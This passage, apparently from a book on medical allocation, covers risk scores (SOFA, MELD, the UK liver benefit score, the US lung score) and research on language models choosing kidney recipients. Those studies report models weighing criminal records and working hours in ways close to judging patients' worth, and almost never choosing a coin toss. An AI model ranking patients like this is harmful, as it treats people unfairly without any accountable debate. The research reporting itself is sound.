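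A score can also sort patients fairly well and still give the wrong risks. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual death rates, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% chance of dying do die. A model can be calibrated for patients overall but overestimate risk for one group and underestimate it for another. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, checked SOFA on more than 110,000 admissions to 27 American hospitals and found this pattern by race, with Black patients dying less often than their scores implied and white patients more often. Typical crisis rules would have wrongly kept about 9% of Black patients out of the top-priority group.

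The kidney points are one likely cause. Someone on long-term dialysis can score the full 4 points for years without being close to death, and kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. The total score doesn't distinguish a long-standing illness from a new emergency, which also gives many disabled patients lower priority.

Hospitals could find such errors by checking models against their own patients. According to a national survey that Mokhtari-Dizaji cites, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, but only 61% of those hospitals had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

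### The American liver score

In liver transplantation, American hospitals were ranking patients by a computed score long before the pandemic. Until 2002 the US network sorted liver patients into broad urgency categories and then largely by waiting time. *Liver allocation in Eurotransplant* quotes the finding that ended this: within each category there was "virtually no relation between waiting time and mortality". The replacement was MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which estimates from blood tests how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. The current version, MELD 3.0, came into use in July 2023:

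MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (women only) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, so a rise in bilirubin from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 2 to 4. The INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The formula raises bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1 to 1, and lowers creatinine values above 3 to 3. It likewise limits sodium to between 125 and 137, and albumin to between 1.5 and 3.5. The result is rounded to the nearest whole number and ranges from 6 to 40.

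A man with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8, a creatinine of 1.5, a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 2.8 has a MELD score of 25.4, which is rounded to 25. A woman with identical results gets 26.7, rounded to 27. The formula gives women extra points because creatinine comes from muscle and women on average have less muscle, so the same reading usually means worse kidneys in a woman, and because women died on the waiting list more often under earlier versions. In its monitoring of the change, UNOS (2025), which has long run the US transplant network, counts transplants by "Recipient Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation".

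Anyone with a calculator can check a MELD score, but the formula covers only blood results. Patients with liver cancer often die because the tumour grows while their blood results still look good, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* explains. In the United States, a transplant programme can therefore request a higher score for a patient whose need the formula understates. Some diagnoses qualify under standing rules. In other cases, a national board decides, according to OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS*.

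MELD also leaves out what happens after the operation. *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation* proposed ranking American patients by how much life a transplant would add over the next five years, and its simulations suggested a gain of more than 2,000 life-years annually. The United States kept MELD, but Britain tried a very similar system to the one proposed.

### The British liver score

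Allen, Taylor and colleagues' *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how, before 2018, each donated liver went to a transplant centre by region, and the centre chose the patient by need. Since March 2018, a computer has ranked patients across the country by their Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines transplant benefit as the difference between a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver and without a transplant.

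Two sets of models produce the score. One predicts how long the patient will live on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long the patient will live after receiving this liver. They use 28 facts about the donor and the recipient. Subtracting the first prediction from the second gives the benefit in days, and the liver goes first to the patient with the largest benefit. Centres send in new blood results to keep the ranking up to date.

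The scheme doesn't cover livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which make up a growing share of the supply. Centres still choose who gets those. Children and the most urgent cases come first under separate rules. About one in ten adults on the list is there because of a "variant syndrome", such as unbearable itching, which can ruin a patient's life without being likely to kill them soon. A survival score can't rank these patients sensibly, so the computer randomly sets aside about 10% of the remaining livers for them.

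Both predictions stop at five years, and this limit causes most of the trouble. Here are two invented patients, with the average number of years each would be alive out of the next five:

| | X, aged 30 | Y, aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| With a transplant | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Gain within five years | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Gain over a lifetime | about 23 | about 9 |

Y gets the liver. The last row assumes that each patient's yearly risk of death stays constant. This overstates Y's gain, because the risk rises with age for people of 60. Even so, X gains more than twice as many years as Y, but X's extra years don't count because they fall after year five. A better operation wouldn't get X the liver either. X would live 3.5 of the five years without a transplant, so even a perfect liver could add only 1.5 years, which is less than Y's 2.5.

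Urgency is a respectable argument for choosing Y, who will probably be dead within two years, while X can wait for another liver. But the public case for the scheme was different. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* promises more life-years from the available livers as well as fewer deaths on the waiting list.

In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the five-year limit to convenience, since the developers had only five years of follow-up data. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. Narayanan and colleagues also noticed that the limit makes predicted survival with a new liver roughly four and a half years for almost everyone, because about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant.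 The ranking then depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant, which the simpler British score used before 2018 already tried to measure.

### Younger patients and cancer patients

The same effect appeared when researchers modelled the score on patients of the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Standard measures of disease severity hardly differed between patients aged 25 to 49 and those over 60, yet the median benefit was 706 days for the younger group and 1,317 for the older. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost identical, so the gap came from predicted survival without one, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. Some of that difference must be real, because a 65-year-old copes worse with a failing liver. But some older patients scored high enough for a likely offer when their liver disease was too mild to meet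 the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to become dangerously ill first.

Narayanan and colleagues retell the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the *Financial Times* interviewed in 2023. She learned of the score by accident, and when she asked the health service how it worked, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She found no appeals process, and her doctors could not overrule the score. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. The specialist had therefore exaggerated, but we would need to know how many younger patients were waiting, and how ill they were, to judge whether they had a fair chance. TechInformed's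 *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

The error with cancer patients was different. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, showed that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raised the predicted survival without a transplant. In its first three years, the score rarely allocated livers to people with cancer. The developers had fitted separate models to cancer and non-cancer patients, and the cancer patients in their data were perhaps healthier in other ways. Each model looked reasonable by itself, so the error showed only when someone ran the same patient through both.

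NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the calculation twice. It introduced new estimates on 4 October 2022, after a first attempt gave results that its *National Liver Offering Scheme* calls "unexpected" and the statisticians re-examined their choice of baseline year. In May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, though the factor was statistically significant. Neither change removed the five-year limit. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked for more weight on later years and a measure of quality of life, and asked whether the cancer correction had worked.

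Waiting-list deaths fell in the scheme's first two years. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it does better than the old system, though they suspect that sharing livers nationally may explain part of the gain. The later record is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10 to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12% since, though Covid disrupted some of those years. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

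A full review of the scheme finished in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to a late draft, says that the review recommended a simpler score based on need, no unadjusted use of age, a tool that lets the people concerned calculate priority scores, and an immediate appeals process. It also complains that changes agreed earlier had waited more than five years. Around the end of 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that implementation would begin, led by two people, including Ian Rowe, a co-author of the letter about implausible output.

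### Predicting cost instead of illness

The British developers wanted to predict years of life but settled for the part they could measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse substitution in software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help with chronic illness. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year and treated high cost as a sign of high need.

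The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses. The reasons for this gap include difficulty in getting to a doctor, and distrust. If the hospital had chosen patients by illness, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

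The software did not use race as an input, so removing race would not have fixed the problem. A calibration test would not have caught it either, because the software predicted costs accurately, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

Obermeyer and his colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators demanded that UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, fix the problem or stop using the product.

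### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Narayanan and colleagues describe an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. If a hospital had used the model to send them home, some of them would have died. Researchers spotted the problem before anyone used the model.

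The reverse mistake is harder to spot. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of survival, when 30 of them would live if treatment continued. The doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from 90. Those 90 die, and three of the other ten survive. When the hospital checks the forecast, it finds three survivors where the model predicted ten, so the model seems to have overestimated survival. If a statistician refits it on these records, the next version will give similar patients a 3% chance.

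Doctors were predicting who would survive long before hospitals had software for it. Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied North American patients who reached hospital alive after a cardiac arrest. A third of those who died in hospital did so after doctors withdrew life support within three days because they expected severe brain damage. Guidelines advise waiting longer because early signs are unreliable. Elmer and colleagues compared this group with similar patients whose treatment continued, and estimated that about 26% of the group would have left hospital alive and 16% would have left with good function. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors may have seen something at the bedside that was missing from the records. Nobody can check the prediction for any individual patient, because the patient died after life support was withdrawn.

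Triage has the same problem because nearly everyone whom a hospital refuses a ventilator will die, and their deaths then enter the records as evidence that people like them die. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can make patients worse off and still pass the usual accuracy tests after a hospital starts using it.

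### A percentage for one person

A 30% chance of survival means that about 30 out of 100 similar people would live. That percentage depends on who counts as similar. Our patient with pneumonia could be grouped with women of 58, people with a SOFA score of 11 or former smokers, and each group has a different death rate. Narrowing the group to people like her in every respect leaves only her, and a survival rate can't be estimated from one person's outcome.

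Li and colleagues (2020) fitted 19 kinds of model to the records of 3.6 million English patients to predict heart attacks and strokes. The models did about equally well overall but disagreed considerably about individuals. For patients with a risk of around 10% according to a standard British formula, one alternative gave risks from 2.9 to 9.2% and another from 2.4 to 7.2%. If a hospital had a cut-off at 8%, its choice of software would determine how it treated many of these patients, and average accuracy gives little reason to prefer one program to another.

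This limits what anyone can know about a patient, which is a separate problem from the moral objection to judging people by statistics. It also affects doctors, who reason from patients they have seen before, usually far fewer than an AI has data on. A planner who must choose among thousands of patients will still save more lives by using group frequencies than by guessing. But the limit makes it hard to defend giving the last bed to a patient with a 71% predicted chance of survival over one with 69%.

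### What better data can repair

Better data can fix the cancer error in the British score, because it was a factual error about how long people live. Better data can also correct or at least reduce SOFA's miscalibration by race, if someone refits the score and counts chronic kidney disease separately.

Collecting more ordinary records won't correct self-fulfilling predictions, because the new records will reflect the same treatment decisions as the old ones. A hospital would need to know how patients with low predicted survival do when they are treated. Hospitals that seldom withdraw care early are one source of this evidence. A lottery among patients near the cut-off would be another, because some patients with low scores would receive treatment by chance. Lotteries are usually defended as fair, and this evidence is a further reason to use them.

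The five-year limit began as a problem of missing data, but even with longer records, somebody would have to decide how far ahead to look, which is much the same as deciding how much a longer future should count. With the constant risks assumed for X and Y, Y still comes first over ten years, and X overtakes Y only when the window reaches about 17 years. Similarly, Obermeyer's team needed data to show that cost was a poor stand-in for illness, but a hospital that runs a programme to save money might want to predict cost.

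A hospital using a calibrated model may have to choose between treating patients with the same risk alike and turning away the same share of potential survivors from each group. Suppose that a model gives every patient a 20% or a 60% risk of dying on a ventilator, that it is perfectly calibrated for two groups, and that the hospital refuses anyone at 60%. In the first group of 100, 80 patients are at low risk and 20 at high risk. In the second group of 100, 40 are at low risk and 60 at high risk, perhaps because of poorer care earlier in life. Of the 72 people in the first group who would survive with a ventilator, the hospital turns away 8, or 11%. In the second group it turns away 24 out of 56, or 43%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when two groups differ in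 their underlying risk and the predictions are imperfect. The hospital could even out the refusals by treating some high-risk patients from the second group, but it would then be turning away people in the first group with the same chance of survival.

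## Turning moral judgements into weights

Once a hospital has predicted who will die soon and who would do well after treatment, it still has to combine the two predictions. Most systems use a weighted sum. The designers convert each fact about a patient into a rating between 0 and 1, multiply each rating by a weight for how much the corresponding aim matters, and add up the results.

An invented patient, P, rates 0.9 on urgency and 0.4 on outcome, so P will probably die soon without treatment but would do only moderately well with it. Another, Q, rates 0.5 on urgency and 0.9 on outcome. If the two aims count equally, Q comes first, by 0.70 to 0.65. If urgency counts for 65% and outcome for 35%, P comes first, by 0.725 to 0.64. The order changes when the weight on urgency passes about 56%. As in the ventilator case, medical facts can't settle the weight.

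Weights determine how much a higher score on one factor can make up for a lower score on another. With equal weights, a tenth of a point on outcome makes up for a tenth of a point on urgency. If urgency counts for 65% and outcome for 35%, it takes nearly two tenths. Real systems have used similar weights. Until 2023, the American lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant, and the score that replaced it weights them equally.

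### The American lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US rules for sharing organs, used to sort lung patients into ordered groups, such as people with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles. A score ranked patients only within their group, so a very sick patient just beyond that distance came after everyone in the closer group. In March 2023 OPTN abolished the groups. Each patient now gets a composite allocation score out of 100 for each donor's lungs, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, publishes the score's current weights, which took effect in May 2026.

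| Factor | Weight from 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
| Distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |
| Blood type that limits the choice of donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
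| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Past donation of an organ | 5 | 4.72 |

The weights are hard to interpret without the rating scales. The scale for survival after a transplant is linear. The rating is the number of days the patient will probably live in the first 1,826 after the transplant, divided by 1,826. The scale for urgency is a curve. If *d* is the number of days the patient will probably live in the next 365 without a transplant, the rating is (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24. The designers chose a curve so that differences would count most among the sickest patients. A patient with a forecast of 200 days rates only 14%, and the rating doesn't reach 50% until the forecast falls to about 74 days.

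In HRSA's invented examples, a 16-year-old with a forecast of 347 days scores 67.6, while a 69-year-old with a forecast of 200 days, who once donated an organ, scores 40.7. Greater urgency earns the older candidate only about three points more. The teenager gets 18.9 points for age and another 14 for being very hard to match. There is a reasonable case for the matching points, since someone who can accept very few donors may wait a long time for another suitable pair of lungs. In practice, youth can count for more than urgency, though a reader who saw only the table might think the opposite. This is because a child gets all of the age points at once, while only a patient close to death gets most of the urgency points.

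### Who chose the weights

OPTN began by asking transplant professionals, patients and other members of the public to compare the aims two at a time, indicating which mattered more and by how much. The request for feedback, in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020), was open from August to October 2020. Suppose someone thinks urgency is twice as important as outcome, and outcome three times as important as efficient transport. The weights are then in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60, 30 and 10%. To be consistent, that person should also think urgency is six times as important as transport. People often give a different figure, so the method uses the weights that come closest to all their answers.

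Maryam Valapour, a lung specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, and her colleagues write that several rounds of preference analysis produced a weight of 15% for the three matching factors and 20% for access by children and past donors. OPTN's lung committee wanted to see the consequences before choosing weights for urgency, outcome and distance, so Valapour's team simulated six sets of weights on patients who had been waiting in 2018 and 2019. Simulated waiting-list deaths fell by 36 to 47%, according to Physician's Weekly, and fell most when urgency counted for more and distance for less. Slides from the Organ Donation Alliance (2021) describe a public tool that let anyone change the weights and see how the order of patients shifted.

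The committee set out its proposal in a briefing paper, OPTN (2021), and the network's board adopted it that December. The weight for children and past donors ended up at 25%, not 20%. It seems sensible that the public advised while the committee and board decided, because "Is urgency more important than outcome?" is nearly impossible to answer well without knowing how much of each is at stake, and people who compare only the names of the two aims aren't told that.

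### What happened after 2023

OPTN (2024) compared the first year of the new score with the year before. The transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. The rate of death or removal from the list for becoming too sick fell by 29%, from 24 to 17. The score probably caused some of the improvement, but a comparison of two years can't show how much, and the supply of donated lungs was also growing.

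Valapour, Masotti and colleagues follow the results for longer in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, but count only deaths. These fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 and rose again to 16.2 in 2024. They think the rise may be temporary, because the sickest patients quickly received lungs under the new score, which left a healthier group waiting for a while.

Patients with blood type O did badly at first. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The simulations behind the policy did not screen out incompatible blood types, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, so the designers could not see how many type O lungs would go to other patients. The board gave type O patients more priority in September 2023, and their lung transplants rose by 11.6% in the next three months, according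 to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. Type O patients still had the lowest transplant rate in 2024, though by then death rates on the list were similar for most blood types. At a committee meeting in May 2025, OPTN (2025) recorded that about 14.5% of type O lungs were still going to patients with other blood types.

The curve for height gives many points to people under 150 cm and far fewer to those slightly taller, so the shortest patients now get transplants faster than those between 150 and 160 cm. That second group had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024. Valapour and colleagues suspect that the scale understates how hard it is to find lungs for this group.

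As a result of the change, the share of transplants in which the lungs travelled 500 miles or more rose from under 15% to over half, although OPTN had expected fewer lungs to need a flight.

### Five points for distance

Long distances made it harder for staff to keep to the list. In October 2025 HRSA reported that organ procurement organisations were going outside the official order more often, and that the increase had coincided with the new score. On 20 November the board used its emergency powers to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) says this should shorten journeys and put fewer hospitals at the top of each list, so that staff keep to the order. The lung committee had "voted unanimously not to change" the points, according to minutes quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation,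 a patient group. The new weights lapse after twelve months unless the board makes them permanent.

The board raised the weight on distance by five points in a hundred, an increase of half. It also replaced the rating scale for distance, which mattered far more for long journeys. Compare two patients who are alike except that one is 400 nautical miles from the donor and the other 1,000. Under the old formulas, the extra 600 miles lowered the second patient's score by about 1.25 points. Under the new one, they lower it by 9, about seven times as much. Suppose the nearer patient is forecast to live 335 days without a transplant. Before the change, the farther patient would have come first with any forecast below about 261 days. Now the forecast has to be below about 99 days.

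The board has a real argument, because an allocation rule protects nobody if staff work around it. It is not yet known whether the new weights will lead to more deaths. In the comments that OPTN published, two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital predicted longer waits and more deaths among older patients with scarred lungs, who may need offers from farther away. Several commenters wanted the network to enforce the existing order instead. Another, Neeraj Sinha, proposed that if distance had to gain five points, all five should come from the 20 for children. Whether or not that was a good proposal, he was right to treat the source of the points as a choice. Cutting everything in proportion was not neutral, because it took points from type O patients two years after the board had decided that they needed more.

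### Learning weights from choices

Researchers can also show people pairs of patients, ask which patient in each pair should be treated, and infer the weights from their answers. Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. The software that arranges kidney swaps looks for the combination that produces the most transplants. Several combinations often tie, and Freedman's team wanted to use people's moral judgements to break the ties.

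The team first asked people which facts about patients should count. They then made up eight patients who were either 30 or 70, had drunk rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A few hundred people recruited online chose between two of these patients at a time. From their choices, the team estimated a score for each type of patient. The chance of someone picking one type over another equals the first type's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If the scores are 3 and 1, for example, people pick the first type 75% of the time. The resulting system favoured younger and healthier patients, as Quartz reported, and light drinkers over heavy ones.

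Because the scores only broke ties, they never reduced the number of transplants. In simulations they changed who got a kidney, and patients of the less popular types went without one more often. The exact scores made little difference as long as they ranked the types in the same order. This is encouraging, since people can probably agree on an order more easily than on numbers. But the finding may not hold for a system like the lung score, where the weights do much more than break ties.

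People can make the same choice between two patients for different reasons. Someone might pass over a heavy drinker for a kidney transplant because the new kidney would fail sooner, or because they blame him for being ill. The first reason is a judgement about benefit and the second is close to selection by worth, but both lead to the same answer and therefore the same weight.

Three of Freedman's co-authors later helped investigate the reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee drawing up rules for allocating kidneys, discussed which facts should count, and then chose between the two patients in each of three pairs. The patients differed in years of life gained, dependants, weight,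 working hours, time on the waiting list and serious crimes. The first pair was tailored to what the participant had called important, and the other two pairs were the same for everyone.

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about what mattered during the interview. One first said that working hours should be irrelevant, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six were unsure of their answers, and some said that more information might change them. The group split 14 to 6 on one of the shared pairs and 12 to 8 on the other. The researchers picked those two pairs because people in an earlier study often reversed their answers to them, so we can't tell from the interviews how often people waver over easier cases, although hard cases are the ones in which weights decide the result.

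Many participants thought that adding up weighted factors best described their own method, but they couldn't give precise weights and didn't reason quite that way. For some, having dependants mattered but the number didn't. A rating scale can capture this by giving the same points for one child as for three. Some participants counted dependants only if the patient was young. A simple weighted sum can't capture that, because the weight given to dependants changes with the patient's age.

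No score could reproduce one participant's method, which was to compare the years of life each patient would gain and consider dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years. L would gain 10 years and has two dependants, M would gain 12 and has one, and N would gain 14 and has none. L ranks above M, and M above N, because they have more dependants. But N ranks above L, because a four-year difference is not close. A score gives each patient a single number, and no three numbers can put L above M, M above N, and N above L.

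Keswani and colleagues take such mismatches as a reason to build better models of how individuals decide. The same mismatches could equally be a reason to distrust the participant's method, which gives no answer if L, M and N all need the same kidney. A weighted sum always produces a consistent order, but we can't claim that it faithfully copies how people think. This matters for anyone who defends a system by saying it only does what the public would do. Researchers have since asked language models to make kidney choices as well.

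### Forty million answers about cars

The largest survey of this kind was about driverless cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website called the Moral Machine and reported the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The scenarios differed in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

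The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. People also tended to save executives over homeless people, and were slightly more likely to save dogs than criminals. Participants were self-selected and mostly young, educated men, so the results do not represent the world's population, but a representative sample would have raised the same moral problem.

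John Harris, who had attacked QALYs in the 1980s, responded with *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He objected to treating a finding about what the public prefers as permission to act on it. Even if most people would rather a car killed a homeless man than an executive, their preference doesn't make killing the homeless man right, and he never agreed to let them vote on it.

The usual reply is that somebody's values have to go into the program. If the public doesn't supply them, engineers or ethicists will, and they have no better claim to decide who dies. Awad and colleagues also pointed out that a solution all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it.

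This reply is right that the values must come from somewhere, but it doesn't answer Harris. A public vote may be a good way to choose among acceptable weights but a bad way to decide which facts may be given weight at all. A German government commission on automated driving had already made this distinction in 2017, when it allowed programming that reduces the number of people hurt but ruled out choosing between people by age, sex or physical condition. The lung score follows a similar order. Federal rules limit what the network may consider, though they allow age, before anyone compares the aims.

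A banned factor can still affect the result, though, as it did with the software that predicted costs. Quartz notes that in 2015 a white American woman of 65 could expect to live four years longer than a Black man of the same age. A weight on years of life would favour her if the designers based their forecasts on such figures.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals had about 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine for their first round and many more staff who needed them. The hospitals used a formula to set the order. Only seven of about 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who did much of the work on Covid wards, were included in the first round, along with some senior doctors who had been seeing patients from home.

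Eileen Guo and Karen Hao (2020) obtained the formula Stanford used to rank hospital staff for Covid vaccines and described it in *This Is the Stanford Vaccine Algorithm That Left Out Frontline Doctors*, in *MIT Technology Review*. It added up points for age, job and state health guidelines. The age points rose steadily, with a bonus for staff over 65 or under 25. Older people are more likely to die of Covid, but this scoring gave few points to most resident doctors, who are in their late twenties or thirties. The job points depended on how common infection was among staff in the same role and department, but residents move between departments and had no fixed location to enter. The formula also gave no points for treating Covid patients, even though that was the main reason for vaccinating hospital staff first.

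When residents protested, an administrator told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work right". People had written its short list of rules and picked the weights, and the computer had added up the points correctly, although some news reports blamed the machine for a bad decision. Stanford's leaders apologised and promised a new plan. Testing the algorithm on one typical resident would have shown them the problem before the first dose arrived.

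## Which patients language models choose

People could read the rules of Stanford's formula to find out why it left out the residents. A language model has no such list of rules, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Researchers therefore study these models much as psychologists study people, by asking them to choose between two patients, changing one fact at a time and counting the answers.

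### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 such pairs to nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, two DeepSeek models and three versions of Google's Gemini. Each patient was between 18 and 90 years old, had up to two alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, and had up to two dependants. In nine of the pairs, the patients differed in only one of these respects. Each model answered the whole set 60 times, in the same order as the human participants in an earlier study.

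When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models agreed with the majority when dependants were the only difference, but disagreed when age or drinking differed too. A model that ignores dependants isn't obviously wrong, since the American lung score doesn't include them either, but it is much harder to think of a rule that would count them against a patient.

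Answers also varied far more from person to person than within any one model. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.24% (Llama 3.3) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) for the models. The majority choice for a model must be its own most common answer, because a model that always opposed the human majority on just one pair would already reach 7.1%.

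Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing a crowd of people with one model that answers 60 times. A hospital would consult a single model repeatedly, they argue, so patients would face that model's spread of answers. That is a good reason for the comparison, but it doesn't show that consistency is a fault. A fixed formula never departs from its own ranking, and patients would have reason to complain if it did. But a committee debated the lung score's weights and published them, while a language model gives the same firm answer to a question that divides people without any such debate behind it.

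### Which fact comes first

To see which facts outweighed others, the researchers reused the eight invented patients from Freedman's study of kidney exchange, who differed in age, drinking and health. They compared the answers of 289 people on all 28 pairs of patients with each model's answers over 30 runs.

Everyone agreed on the two strongest patients and the two weakest. Among the other four, people mostly gave more weight to age than to drinking, so they ranked a 30-year-old heavy drinker above a 70-year-old light drinker in the same health. Many of the models gave more weight to drinking. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the light drinker every time, whatever the patients' ages or health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Only two of the Gemini models ranked the eight patients as people did.

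A weighted sum shows how these patterns differ. Suppose youth counts for 45%, light drinking for 35% and good health for 20%. Youth outweighs light drinking alone, but a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks scores 55, against 45 for a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer. Some people chose in this way. If youth counts for more than 50%, the other two facts together can't outweigh it. The DeepSeek models' answers fit a weight above 50%, although no committee chose that weight.

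Another set of pairs came from a study of how stable people's choices are, with 150 human respondents. When one patient was better on every count, over 90% of people usually agreed on whom to choose, and the models agreed with them. When people were split, most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. Often nothing else about a patient could offset a record of more serious crimes. Giving weight to working hours and criminal records comes close to selecting patients by their worth, and the models did this more than people did on these pairs.

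The human answers came from three earlier studies. Dickerson and colleagues say the respondents were mainly from Western, educated, rich societies, but never describe them as doctors, and Freedman's team had recruited its participants online. The results therefore show how some models differ from some members of the public, and transplant specialists might differ from both. Press coverage nevertheless described the results as a disagreement between AI and doctors. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026), for example, contrasted chatbots with "human doctors".

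### The missing coin toss

The researchers then presented the 14 pairs again with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it for pairs of every type. The models hardly ever did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often among them, did so much less often than people. The researchers also tried other ways of declining to choose, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but all the models still nearly always chose a patient.

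A hospital that wants to draw lots between patients with roughly equal claims would have to write the lottery into the procedure itself, because a model that nearly always picks one patient will not show the staff which cases were close.

Further training on people's decisions made the models better at predicting them. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller open models on 30 of each person's decisions, and tested them on the other ten. Before this training, the models predicted 54 to 58% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Afterwards, they predicted 69 to 77% correctly.

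The best of the language models tested, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, matched people's choices 76.7% of the time. A decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, reached 77.6% from the same data. A hospital that wanted to copy these people's choices could therefore use the tree, which a patient's lawyer could read.

When the data included coin tosses, the trained models began to use them too. But more than 60% of their tosses were in cases that the person had decided, and they missed over 75% of the cases in which the person had tossed a coin. A hospital that used these tosses to select hard cases for human review would mostly select cases that a person had been able to decide.

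### Blame without consequences

Three of the same four researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, later got almost the opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). They tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This made 19 versions in all.

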